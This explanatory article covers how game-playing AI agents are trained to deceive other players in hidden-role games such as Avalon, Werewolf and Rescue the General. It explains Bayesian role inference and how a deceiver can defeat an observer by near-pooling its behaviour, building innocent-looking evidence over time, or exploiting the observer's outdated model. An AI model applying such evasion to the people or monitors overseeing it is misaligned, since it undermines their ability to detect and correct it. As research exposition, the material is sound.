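# Deception as belief manipulation in game-playing AI

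## Hidden roles, beliefs and policies

In a hidden-role game, each player has a role, such as membership of a team, that some or all of the other players do not know. Popular examples include Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us. Players watch one another for evidence of who is on which side, and because they all know this, they benefit from considering what others will infer from their actions. Some artificial-intelligence researchers have built software players that calculate these effects. Such a player practises deception as belief manipulation by predicting what the others believe about its role and tending to choose actions that make those beliefs less accurate.

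*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) turned the idea into a training method called Bayesian belief manipulation and tried it in a new game inspired by parlour games.

### Avalon and Werewolf

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes a program trained to play five-player Avalon, in which three members of the Resistance play against two Spies. The Spies know each other. One Resistance member, Merlin, also knows who the Spies are, and the other two know only their own roles. In each of up to five rounds, a player proposes two or three people for a mission, and all five vote openly on the proposal. If five proposals in a row are rejected, the Spies win immediately. Once a proposal is approved, the people on the mission vote secretly on whether it succeeds. Resistance members must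 vote for success, Spies may vote either way, and a single fail vote makes the mission fail. Everyone learns how many fail votes there were, but not who cast them. The Spies win if three missions fail. If three succeed, one of the Spies, the Assassin, guesses which player is Merlin. The Spies win if the guess is correct, and otherwise the Resistance wins.

Misleading other players is good play for both teams. A Spy who votes for success gives up a chance at sabotage but looks loyal. *AvalonBench* (2023), a test of language models on the game, explains that in the Resistance, Merlin has to steer the team discreetly, and ordinary members often pretend to have hidden knowledge so that the Spies will mistake them for Merlin.

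Werewolf, also known as Mafia, is played mainly through conversation. The version in *WOLF* (2025) has eight players: two Werewolves, four Villagers, a Seer and a Doctor. At night the Werewolves choose a victim, the Doctor picks someone to protect and the Seer learns one player's role. By day the players find out who died, argue about it and vote on whom to exile, which requires a majority. The village wins if it gets rid of both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they are at least as numerous as the other players. *Beyond What to Say* (2026) gives the rules of AIWolfDial 2026, a competition for programs that play Werewolf in ordinary language.

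### Agents, policies and beliefs

An agent is anything that takes in observations and picks actions, and here it is nearly always a program controlling one player. Its policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each situation. A Spy's policy might be to sabotage the first mission with probability 0.3 and the last with probability 1. A Resistance member on the same mission must vote for success, so its policy gives that vote probability 1. The policy a player follows when it has a given role is called a role-conditioned policy. Observers can learn about a player's role from its votes and other actions only because these policies differ between roles.

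A reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing, such as +1 for a win and -1 for a loss. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts by playing more or less at random. Over an enormous number of games, a training algorithm gradually makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Designers can add their own rewards to the game's score, such as a deception bonus.

A large game has too many situations for a policy to be written down as a table. Serrino and colleagues calculated that five-player Avalon has at least 10<sup>56</sup> situations that players can tell apart, more than the number of positions in chess. The policy is therefore usually a neural network that takes the situation as input and outputs a probability for each action.

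An agent's input is never the full state of the game, because each agent observes only part of it. An agent's history is everything it has observed so far, and two players can have different histories of the same game. Suppose two people go on a mission and it fails with one fail vote. The three who stayed behind know that at least one of the two is a Spy. If one of the two is a Resistance member, she knows that the other is a Spy, because she didn't cast the fail vote herself.

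A belief is a probability distribution over what an agent does not know, which here mostly means other players' roles. The Avalon program holds its belief over complete assignments of roles to players. With five players there are 60 of these, and the program treats them as equally likely before anyone acts. A player who has seen her own role has fewer assignments to consider, and the number depends on the role. An ordinary Resistance member still has 24, while the Spy who is not the Assassin has three, because he only has to find out which of his three opponents is Merlin. The players with the most reason to mislead therefore start with much better information.

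### Rescue the General

Aitchison and colleagues decided against using Avalon because too much of the game is public. Only the roles and the identity of the saboteur are secret. They wanted a game whose players could hold quite different beliefs about what was happening, so they created Rescue the General.

In the main scenario, four blue soldiers, one red and one green start near one another on a grid of 32 by 32 tiles, with a general somewhere on the map. Blue wants to rescue the general by dragging him to the edge of the map, which takes two soldiers working together. Each blue soldier has a marker that shows the general's direction. Red has no marker and wants to find the general and kill him. Green is a lumberjack who collects points for harvesting the ten trees and has no stake in the general's fate.

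On each turn a soldier can move one tile or shoot in one of the four compass directions. The soldiers cannot talk. Blue and green see five tiles around them and red sees six, but red must come within three tiles of the general to spot him for the first time. Under the default settings, one shot kills a soldier, and the shooter then waits ten turns before firing again. The game stops after 500 steps if neither red nor blue has won.

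| Event | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red kills the general | +10 | 0 | -10 |
| Blue rescues the general | -10 | 0 | enough to bring blue's total to 10 |
| Time runs out | +5 | 0 | -5 |
| Green harvests a tree | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| A blue soldier first reaches the general | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| The general moves closer to the edge | 0 | 0 | a twentieth of what blue still lacks to reach 10 |

Two scoring rules matter for deception. Red earns 5 points from a stalemate, so a red soldier does fairly well just by keeping blue confused until time runs out. Killing another soldier earns no points for any team, so it is only worth doing if that soldier is in the way.

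Every soldier wears a unique colour, so the others can keep track of who did what, but blue and green soldiers cannot see which team anyone else is on, even their own teammates. A blue soldier should begin by giving each of the other five a three-in-five chance of being blue, a one-in-five chance of being the lumberjack, and a one-in-five chance of being red. Blue needs a partner to move the general, so trusting nobody ends in a timeout. Trusting the wrong soldier can lead red to the place it is searching for.

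Aitchison and colleagues write at one point that no soldier knows any other's identity, but their default settings and results both contradict this for red, which sees the team of every soldier in view. The settings are the better guide. Under them, red doesn't have to infer anything about the soldiers it can see, so its only difficulty is what they infer about red.

The game's design also included a voting system for expelling suspects, as in Werewolf, but the agents never learned to use it well and the experiments did not include it. A blue soldier that suspects another player can therefore shoot or keep its distance, but it cannot try to convince the others.

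### False beliefs, first and second order

Theory of mind is the ability to represent other agents' beliefs and goals. Psychologists test for it with stories about false beliefs, the best known of which is the Sally-Anne test. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there. A child who answers "in the box" has reported the marble's actual location instead of using Sally's belief.

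In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built a false-belief test for software agents. The agents moved around a grid in search of a favourite object, could see only a window of five tiles by five, and had to reach an intermediate goal first. When an agent reached that goal, the objects sometimes changed places. If this happened out of sight, the agent carried on as though its favourite were still in the old spot. A second network, which saw the whole grid and had to predict the agent's behaviour, correctly expected this, even when its training had contained no such swaps. It somewhat overestimated how much distant changes affected the agent. Watching competent agents with limited sight was enough for the network to learn to make these predictions, and Rabinowitz and colleagues do not credit any special feature of its design.

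First-order theory of mind is reasoning about what someone else believes about the world, and second-order theory of mind is reasoning about what they believe about one's own mind. Aitchison and colleagues illustrate the second kind with a moment from Rescue the General. Red has the general in its sights to the east, and a blue soldier with a limited field of view is close by. Red has to judge whether shooting east would give it away.

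Red can first ask what blue knows about the map, and in particular whether blue knows that the general is over there. That is a first-order question, and the answer doesn't settle the matter. What blue makes of the shot depends on what blue thinks red has seen. If blue believes that red knows where the general is, then firing in that direction is something only a red soldier would do. If blue has no idea that there is a general in the line of fire, the same shot may pass for a shot at something else. So red has to estimate blue's estimate of red's own knowledge, which is second-order. (As a dilemma the example is slightly artificial, since a hit would kill the general and end the game in red's favour. The reasoning carries over to less final moves, such as walking towards the general or following a blue soldier who seems to know the way.)

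One could continue indefinitely, to what blue thinks red thinks blue thinks and beyond. Aitchison and colleagues stop at second order because deeper levels brought little further benefit in simulations by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, reported in *How Much Does it Help to Know What She Knows you Know?*

### Acting on another player's belief

Unlike the observing network in the Sally-Anne experiment, which cannot change what the agent on the grid believes, a red soldier gives other players evidence about itself with every step. The central modelling idea is that the actor treats another player's belief as a feature of the world that its actions can change, much as they can change the general's position. Walking over to the trees uses up time that red could spend searching, but it may also raise the probability blue assigns to red being the lumberjack. For an ordinary agent whose only reward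 is the game's score, this change in blue's belief affects the reward only if it alters the final result, perhaps hundreds of steps later. An agent that manipulates beliefs estimates the change directly when it acts.

To do that, it needs an account of how the observer learns from actions and a formula that turns the expected change in belief into reward. For the first, Aitchison and colleagues assume that the observer follows Bayes' rule. The belief concerns only the actor's role, so misleading blue about where the general is would earn no bonus unless it also misled blue about who red is. Whether lowering someone's confidence in the truth is enough to count as deceiving them depends on the definition of deception, and philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several.

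The oldest of this idea's several precursors is the signalling game from game theory. A sender with a private type chooses an action, and a receiver sees the action, revises its belief about the type and responds. *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception* (2018) applies this scheme to computer security, where a typical deception is the honeypot, a decoy machine that the defender passes off as an ordinary computer. In such studies the deceiver usually faces one explicit choice, whether to disguise, whereas Red faces hundreds of small choices, none of them explicitly marked as deceptive.

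In hypergames, which Bennett introduced in 1977, players can disagree about what game they are in. Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, give the example of rock-paper-scissors against somebody who has never heard of scissors. That player thinks paper is unbeatable, since it beats rock and ties with itself, so an opponent who knows the full rules can win every time. Aitchison and colleagues say that Rescue the General can be seen as a hypergame because the players do not know each other's roles. The comparison is loose, because the player in the example does not know that a move is missing, whereas a blue soldier trained on the game has learned to allow for a red soldier in the group. Limited vision makes the comparison more apt, since a blue soldier can be wrong about what has just happened on the other side of the map.

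Aitchison and colleagues say they based their model on *Practical Specification of Belief Manipulation in Games* (Eger and Martens, 2017). The paper presents a programming language for games such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Each action in the language has an actual effect and a separate appearance to each player. When someone peeks at a card, the peeker learns which card it is, and the others learn only that the peeker now knows. The language can also express an action that leads a player to suspect something untrue, and the system can search for a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal. Its beliefs are all-or-nothing, so a player believes something if it holds in every world the player considers possible. A blue soldier who has watched a stranger spend forty turns among the trees cannot rule anything out but has good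 reason to revise how likely each possibility is, and the model needs probabilities to represent that change.

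## Inferring a role when the policies are known

An observer who knows how each role behaves can infer a player's role from their actions. The standard tool is Bayes' rule. To apply it, Aitchison and colleagues also assume that everyone knows every role's policy.

A simplified version of Rescue the General is enough to show the calculation. Swap the lumberjack for a fifth blue soldier, so that everyone is either red or blue. A blue observer now has five strangers around it, exactly one of them red. Before anyone moves, it gives each stranger a probability of 0.2 of being red and 0.8 of being blue, and this starting belief is the prior. Then one of the strangers gets near the general. Say that in this position a red soldier approaches the general with probability 0.6 and a blue soldier with probability 0.3, and that a soldier who doesn't approach wanders off. (These probabilities are invented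 for the example.)

The observer multiplies the prior for each role by the probability that the role's policy assigns to the observed action. For an approach, this gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for red and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for blue. The products add up to 0.36, the probability the observer gave an approach before seeing it. Dividing both products by 0.36, a step called normalisation, makes them add up to 1. The result is the posterior, the observer's new belief.

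| | Red | Blue | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Prior × probability of approaching | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Posterior after an approach | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1 |
| Prior × probability of wandering | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Posterior after wandering | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1 |

In general, for an action a, an actor's history h and a set of roles z, the rule is

P(red | a, h) = π<sub>red</sub>(a | h) × P(red) / Σ<sub>z</sub> π<sub>z</sub>(a | h) × P(z)

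where π<sub>z</sub> is the policy of role z. The history has to be the actor's own, because a policy responds to what the player itself has seen. An observer usually has to guess at that, but here it can see whatever the actor sees.

A red soldier is twice as likely to approach as a blue one, but the observer should still think this soldier is probably blue, because blue strangers outnumber red ones four to one. The update ratio, ρ, is the posterior divided by the prior. For a soldier who really is red, ρ is 0.333 / 0.2 = 1.67 after an approach and 0.625 after wandering. Aitchison and colleagues call ρ a Bayes factor, although statisticians normally use that term for the ratio between the probabilities the two policies give the observed action, which for an approach is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2.

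Before the soldier acts, the observer expects it to approach with probability 0.36 and wander with probability 0.64. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.2, the same as the prior. This always happens with Bayes' rule, because an observer cannot expect in advance that the evidence will push its belief in a particular direction. But if the soldier is red and follows the red policy, the observer's average belief in red rises to 0.6 × 0.333 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.25. To keep the average below 0.2, a red soldier must approach less than 36% of the time, which departs from the policy the observer assumes for red. A deceiver can therefore lower the belief on average only if the observer's idea of the policies is out of date.

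### Adding up evidence over time

Every further action calls for another update, with the last posterior as the new prior. The arithmetic is simpler in odds. The prior odds of red against blue are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. An approach multiplies the odds by 2, giving 1 to 2, which is the same as a probability of 0.333. Wandering multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

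log-odds after n actions = prior log-odds + Σ<sub>t</sub> log [π<sub>red</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>) / π<sub>blue</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | h<sub>t</sub>)]

With natural logarithms, the observer's log odds that the soldier is red start at -1.39, rise by 0.69 each time the soldier approaches and fall by 0.56 each time it wanders. Two approaches bring the log odds to zero, or even odds, and a third makes red twice as likely as blue. An approach followed by wandering leaves the probability of red at 0.222, slightly above the initial 0.2. The order makes no difference as long as the policies give the same probabilities each time. If a red soldier is more likely to approach when nobody is looking, each term has to use the probabilities for that moment, but the observer still adds the terms.

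A patient deceiver can use this. After a red soldier wanders ten times, the observer's belief that it is red is below 0.001, and the soldier could then approach the general about eight times before the observer was as suspicious as at the start. Update ratios are not constant in the same way. The second approach in a row raises the probability of red from 0.333 to 0.5, so ρ is only 1.5, although the evidence is as strong as it was the first time.

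With three roles, the log-odds between any two still add up in this way. The log-odds of red against "not red" are harder to update, because "not red" is a mixture of blue and green whose proportions change as evidence comes in.

### Beliefs about everyone at once

The observer in the example knows that exactly one of the five strangers is red, but it has not yet used this fact. If one soldier approaches and the observer updates its belief about that soldier alone, its five probabilities of red add up to 0.333 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.133, when they should add up to 1.

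The remedy is to keep a probability for each complete assignment of roles. There are five, one for each stranger who might be the red soldier, and each starts at 0.2. When the first soldier approaches, the probability of the assignment that makes it red is multiplied by 0.6 and the other four by 0.3. After normalisation, the probability that the first soldier is red is 0.333, as before, and the probability for each of the others has fallen from 0.2 to 0.167 without their doing anything. If the first soldier had wandered instead, the probability for each of the others would have risen to 0.219. A red soldier can therefore make itself seem less likely to be red by acting innocently or by waiting for a blue soldier to do something suspicious.

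In Avalon, these links between players can reveal a player's role with certainty. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) gives a puzzle with five players, two of them evil. A mission with Alice and Bob fails, and so does one with Carol and Dave. Each evil player sabotages a mission with probability 0.7. The task is to work out how likely each player is to be evil.

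There are ten possible pairs of evil players. Each failed mission must have included at least one evil player, so the pair must consist of one person from each mission, which leaves four possibilities. All four make the two failures equally likely, so the 0.7 cancels out. Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave each have a 0.5 probability of being evil, and Eve, who has never been on a mission, is certainly good. Two of the smaller DeepSeek-R1 language models got this wrong, and the answer quoted in the paper gives every player a probability of 0.5. Larger models solved it but also had trouble as games went on.

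A list of five separate probabilities would lose some information. It would show Alice and Bob at 0.5 each, which would also be correct if their roles were independent and there were a one-in-four chance that both were evil. The joint belief rules out both being evil. If Alice later turns out to be good, Bob must be evil, and the probabilities for Carol and Dave don't change.

### DeepRole

In the example, the policies were given. DeepRole, Serrino and colleagues' Avalon-playing program, computes its policies with counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that had already produced very strong poker programs.

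Counterfactual regret minimisation starts with an arbitrary strategy for every player and improves it over many rounds of simulated play. At each decision, the algorithm calculates an action's regret, which is how much better the player would have done by always choosing that action there, with everything else unchanged. The regret is counterfactual because the algorithm weights the result by the chance that the other players' choices and the deal of the roles would lead to this decision, as though the player had been trying to get there. The algorithm adds up the regrets over the rounds, and the next strategy chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. If three actions have totals of 3, 1 and -2, the player next chooses them with probabilities 0.75, 0.25 and 0. DeepRole uses a variant that resets negative totals to zero, so an action that did badly early on can be chosen again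 sooner. The final strategy is an average of the strategies over the rounds.

For two players with opposed interests, this procedure provably approaches a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. There is no such guarantee for five-player Avalon, and Serrino and colleagues tested whether the procedure would still produce good play. The strategies it produces can include bluffs when bluffing helps the player.

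DeepRole computes a strategy for every player in every role, so it has all the probabilities required to apply Bayes' rule. For each of the 60 possible role assignments, it multiplies the prior by the probability of each player's actions, given what that player would know if the assignment were true. It then normalises the 60 results.

Secret votes on missions complicate this. Suppose two players go on a mission that fails, and an assignment of roles places both in the Resistance. The algorithm computes each player's probabilities separately, and in this assignment it assumes both voted for success, as Resistance members must. The product of these probabilities doesn't account for the mission's failure, so the assignment keeps some probability even though it is impossible. DeepRole therefore adds a deductive step that sets the probability of every assignment contradicting the public record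 to zero. It also deduces secret actions. If an assignment puts only one Spy on a failed mission, that Spy must have cast the fail vote, and the program can calculate how likely the Spy's strategy was to do so.

Avalon is too big to search to the end, so DeepRole looks ahead only to the next proposal and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the position there. There are 45 of these networks, one for each combination of missions won, missions lost and proposals made in the round. Each network takes the current proposer and the belief over the 60 assignments, and estimates the probability that the Resistance wins under each assignment. A fixed calculation then turns these probabilities into a value for each player in each state of private knowledge. Serrino and colleagues trained the networks without data from human games, working backwards from the end of the game so that the networks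 for late positions could help produce training data for earlier ones. Each network had 120,000 positions for training and validation, and the whole process took about 48 hours on 480 processor cores and one graphics processor.

DeepRole was compared with five other programs: one that plays at random, one that follows hand-written logical rules, one that uses regret minimisation on a simplified version of the game, and two that search by sampling possible hidden states. Either DeepRole or one of these programs joined a group of four players, zero to four of whom were also DeepRole. Each group was tested over more than 20,000 simulated games. DeepRole won more often than the other program in the same seat in most cases, and in every case where at least two of the other four players were also DeepRole.

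The games against people took place on ProAvalon, a website for Avalon players. The table gives the win rate of the fifth player in a group.

| Other four players | Fifth player | Overall | As Resistance | As Spy | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | DeepRole | 46.9% | 34.4% | 65.6% | 7,500 |
| DeepRole | Human | 38.8% | 25.6% | 57.8% | 1,451 |
| Humans | DeepRole | 60.0% | 51.4% | 67.4% | 80 |
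| Humans | Human | 48.1% | 40.3% | 59.7% | 1,675 |

The eight-point gap among DeepRole players is solid. The more striking result, that four humans do better with DeepRole than with another human, is based on 80 games. The overall gap of 12 points is about twice its standard error, but the gap for each team separately is not much larger than its own standard error. The humans knew which players were programs. They could also chat, while DeepRole neither wrote nor read messages and had to infer everything from proposals, votes and results.

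When DeepRole played for the Resistance with four humans, its belief in the correct pair of Spies rose quickly in games where three missions succeeded, but it had often failed to identify them in games where three missions failed. The strategies it computed for itself were evidently close enough to human play to be useful as likelihoods, though the calculation does not require this. In one recorded game, a human Merlin kept proposing teams without a Spy on them, which is much more likely from a player who knows who the Spies are. DeepRole, playing the Assassin, identified him at the end and won.

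Serrino and colleagues also tested the program with parts removed. In one version, they replaced the layer that estimates win probabilities with a more generic one. In another, they also took out the deduction step. The full program was the strongest of the three, and the version without either feature was the weakest. They compared the versions by modelling a population of players who switch to whichever program is winning, a method that ranks the programs but does not give win rates. In the same kind of comparison, versions that ran 100 rounds of regret minimisation before each move had an advantage over those that ran 30 or 10.

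Four years later, in *Hidden-Role Games*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) computed exact solutions for Avalon with five and six players. They showed that the problem becomes manageable if players can exchange private messages, because the loyal majority can then use cryptography to act as though a trusted coordinator were advising them. If the teams were public, the Resistance could win every five-player game. With hidden teams and no special roles, its best strategy wins 30% of the time against the best possible Spies, and adding Merlin raises this to two-thirds. DeepRole's Resistance won 34.4% of its games against DeepRole Spies with Merlin in play. The gap does not measure how badly DeepRole played, because its players could not send messages and the two versions of the game treat repeated rejections of a proposal differently.

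Carminati and colleagues also had to decide who knows whose policy. In their equilibrium, the Resistance commits to a strategy and the Spies respond knowing what it is. The game would be pointless if the Spies had to commit first, because the Resistance could then choose a long random password and announce it in the opening round, and anyone who failed to say it would be a Spy.

### Learning to predict roles directly

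An observer can also train a network on examples of behaviour instead of relying on known policies. ToMnet, which Rabinowitz and colleagues used in their false-belief test, works this way, without a predefined set of roles or a formula for updating. It has three parts. The first condenses an agent's past games into a short list of numbers that describes its character. The second does the same for the agent's actions in the current game, to approximate its state of mind. The third uses both lists and the current position to predict what the agent will do next.

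Rabinowitz and colleagues' simplest experiment used agents with no goals. Each agent chose among five actions with fixed probabilities, which were drawn differently for different populations. In one population nearly every agent strongly preferred a single action, while agents in another were much more erratic. An observer who sees an agent step left once should be almost certain that it will step left again if it comes from the first population, and considerably less certain if it comes from the second. ToMnet, trained separately on each population, came close to the exact Bayesian answer in both. It made worse predictions about agents from a population it had not trained on, because it had learned the wrong prior for them. When trained on a mixture of the two populations, it learned to allow for both kinds of agent.

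Rabinowitz and colleagues regard this as unsurprising, since others had already shown that networks trained on many related tasks tend to approximate Bayesian inference. The practical advantage is speed, because the heavy computation happens during training. The method also doesn't require anyone to specify how the agents behave. In a later experiment, ToMnet separated agents without memory into those that followed walls on the left and those that followed them on the right, a difference its designers had not known about. But ToMnet always received the whole grid as input, and the agents it observed had no incentive to mislead it.

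Rahimirad and colleagues combine direct prediction with a joint belief. Their Avalon program, GRAIL, uses a network trained on more than 100,000 recorded games to estimate whether a given player is evil from the teams, votes and mission results. It then finds the most likely assignment of roles with exactly two evil players. A language model can raise or lower each estimate based on the conversation. GRAIL plays only for the good side, without Merlin, and won 67% of its games in a controlled study with novice human players.

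*CSP4SDG* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the joint belief but uses neither policies nor training games. A language model turns the record of a game into constraints. Facts such as a failed mission eliminate role assignments, while players' claims and suspicions raise the scores of the assignments that agree with them. The scores are then normalised into probabilities. In Avalon games where the good players told the truth about their roles, the method identified exact roles 60% of the time from the viewpoint of an ordinary Resistance member, against 13% for a language model alone and 33% for guessing. From the public record alone, it identified them 34% of the time, against 27% for guessing. The paper does not compare the method with DeepRole, which ignores conversation and is trained to win games.

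The agents in Rescue the General predict one another's roles with a trained neural network, which Aitchison and colleagues acknowledge does not explicitly carry out Bayesian updates. The researchers treat observers as Bayesian because they found this an effective model for the deceiver to use. ToMnet's results make that model plausible for a network that has observed many agents from the population it is judging, but a red soldier changes that population as it learns to deceive.

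## Why roles and policies are hard to infer together

An observer who knows the players' policies can use Bayes' rule to infer their roles from their actions. An observer who knows everyone's role can learn how each role behaves by counting how often it takes each action. A player among strangers usually knows neither. Aitchison and colleagues argue that assuming known policies is less limiting than it sounds, because a player only needs to know the set of policies the others might be following, which could be very large. But a larger set also contains more explanations for any given action, and if it includes a policy of acting at random, there is a possible explanation for every action.

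### Which role is which

Suppose half of all soldiers are red and half are blue, and that red soldiers approach the general with probability 0.6 and blue ones with probability 0.3. An observer who doesn't know these numbers watches thousands of soldiers make one decision each and sees 45% of them approach. That rate fits 0.6 and 0.3, but also 0.9 and 0, or 0.45 for both.

The observer learns more by watching each soldier twice. If every soldier approached with probability 0.45, about 20% would approach both times, but the observer sees 22.5% do so. Knowing that there are two groups of equal size, it can calculate that soldiers in one group approach with probability 0.6 and those in the other with probability 0.3. It still can't tell which group is red, because all the frequencies would stay the same if red and blue exchanged policies, no matter how many soldiers it watched or for how long.

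Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited data would be enough to recover its parameters, a property that *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) examines for models of how people choose. Here the data determine the two policies but not which role each belongs to. A Bayesian observer who starts by considering the two labellings equally likely may become nearly certain which group a soldier is in and still assign a probability of 0.5 to that soldier being red.

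Several kinds of information can settle which group has which role. If there are four blue soldiers for every red one, the smaller group must be red. The rules of Avalon forbid a Resistance member from casting a fail vote, so a player whom the mission results expose as a saboteur is a Spy, and other players who behave the same way probably are too. Many parlour games reveal everyone's role at the end, and once the groups are clear, one revealed role is enough to identify both. Without any of this information, an observer can fall back on each role's goals. Red soldiers are looking for the general, so those who approach him more often may be red, but blue soldiers also want to reach him, and a careful red soldier might hang back.

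### Goals and competence

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone act and tries to infer the reward they are pursuing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined whether this can work when nobody knows how rational the person is. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy perfectly and has to infer both parts from it.

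An observer cannot infer a person's reward function from their policy without further assumptions. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. More observations cannot help, because this is true even when the observer can already predict everything the person will do.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair of planner and reward function. They describe three absurd explanations. In one, the person wants nothing and just follows the policy. In another, the person wants only to do whatever the policy prescribes, and does it. In the third, the person wants to avoid doing what the policy prescribes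 but always does it. A few short operations turn the policy into any of these, so none is much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart in which the person has the opposite goals and a planner that always pursues the opposite of its goals. This counterpart predicts the same behaviour and is about equally complex.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and only four tens would beat it. Bob is unlikely to hold the two missing tens, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and think, judging by the cards, that he has the weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, judging by his confidence, that he has the stronger one. The two rewards are exact opposites, and both lead a rational Alice to call. Reading her program might show which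 reward she has, if its variables mean what their names suggest. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would also help, assuming she is competent enough to use that knowledge.

Avalon players face much the same problem when someone keeps approving teams that turn out to include a Spy. That person could be a Spy playing well or a Resistance member playing badly. The problem is easier than the general one because the rules set each team's goal, which leaves only a few possible rewards. The observer still doesn't know the planner, so it has to assume something about how well people play.

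Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the minimum complexity, but they only conjecture that the sensible one is not. In support, they point out that describing human biases takes a great many numbers, that people disagree about what counts as a bias, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for separating biases from goals. This shows that the sensible explanation is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that generates it might contain the person's real goals and habits of thought. The simplicity argument could also wrongly imply that simplicity is no help in physics, since a law that lists everything that happens would "explain" the history of the universe, yet physicists prefer simple laws with some success. One answer is that physicists mainly use simplicity to make predictions, whereas this observer can already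 predict everything and only has to decide which part of the prediction to call a goal.

The mirror image is harder to dismiss, although its extra minus signs make it slightly longer. If they add three bits to the program, the usual way of favouring short programs gives odds of eight to one against it. No observation will change those odds, so the observer is relying on a small feature of the programming language to decide whether somebody wants a thing or its opposite.

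In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) takes the result to show that an observer needs some assumptions that do not come from watching behaviour, such as "people are at least weakly rational". He warns against reading it as general scepticism. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of preferences and biases are enough for a program to make sense of psychology papers and novels, which contain far more examples. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that the program's categories fail outside the labelled cases, however intelligent it is. In a comment on the essay, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of, since a bias may affect one more than the other.

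Programs often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often but make random mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that when a person is systematically irrational, this assumption can make the program's inferences worse than its prior. Getting only the type of irrationality right improved the inferences considerably.

Language models offer another source of assumptions. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) presents thought-tracing, a method for inferring what a character in a text is thinking. A language model proposes four hypotheses about the character's thoughts. Whenever the character acts, the model rates how likely the action would be under each hypothesis, using six options that range from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The method doesn't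 require anyone to write down a policy, because the model uses what it has learned about people from human writing. That knowledge may not help much in predicting a red soldier that learned to play against other programs.

### Roles that act alike

An observer who does not know which of two policies belongs to which role can still sort players into two groups by their behavior, but cannot tell which role each group has. When different roles pool, meaning they behave the same way, the observer cannot separate the groups either. If red and blue soldiers both approach with probability 0.3, each approach multiplies the odds by 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, so the posterior still equals the prior after a thousand approaches, even if the observer knows the policies.

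Near-pooling is almost as effective. In the earlier example, where red approaches with probability 0.6 and blue with 0.3, each decision by a red soldier adds 0.19 on average to the log-odds that it is red. Starting from a prior of 0.2, an observer needs about seven decisions to reach even odds. If red lowers its probability of approaching to 0.31, the average gain falls to 0.00024 and the observer needs nearly 6,000 decisions, but a game of Rescue the General lasts at most 500 steps.

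A better inference method cannot recover information that the actions do not contain, but a change of situation can make pooling a worse strategy. Once the Resistance has won two missions in Avalon, a Spy on the next mission has to sabotage it or let the Resistance win a third, after which the Spies can win only by guessing Merlin. Players can therefore learn more by sending a suspect on that mission than on the first one. Blue is less able to force such a choice in Rescue the General, because a stalemate suits red. Red can behave like a blue soldier for the whole game, as long as the real blue soldiers don't rescue the general.

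### What the player had seen

Even if an observer knows each role's policy and the policies differ, it may not know which part of a policy applies, because it has not seen everything the player has seen.

In Aitchison and colleagues' example of red firing east at the general, the blue soldier nearby should know from its marker that he lies somewhere to the east. It may not know whether the shooter has seen him. Say that a red soldier who has seen the general there fires with probability 0.9, and a blue one with probability 0.01, since killing him would cost blue the game. A soldier of either team who has not seen him fires east with probability 0.05, at something else. (These numbers are again invented.) With a prior of 0.2 for red, the same shot leads to very different conclusions:

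| Probability that the shooter had seen the general | Probability of the shot if red | Probability of the shot if blue | Posterior for red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.135 | 0.046 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

The calculation averages over the histories the shooter might have:

P(a | z) = Σ<sub>h</sub> P(h | z) × π<sub>z</sub>(a | h)

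The probability of a history can depend on the role. For example, a red soldier has to come closer to the general than a blue one does to see him. A soldier that has never been closer than four tiles to the general may well have seen him if it is blue, but not if it is red.

Aitchison and colleagues' formula uses one estimated history instead of averaging over possible histories. If there is a 0.1 chance that the shooter had seen the general, an observer that adopts the more likely history will ignore the shot and keep its belief at 0.20, when it should raise it to 0.42. In practice, their network predicts the action probabilities directly, so it may learn to average over histories without representing them.

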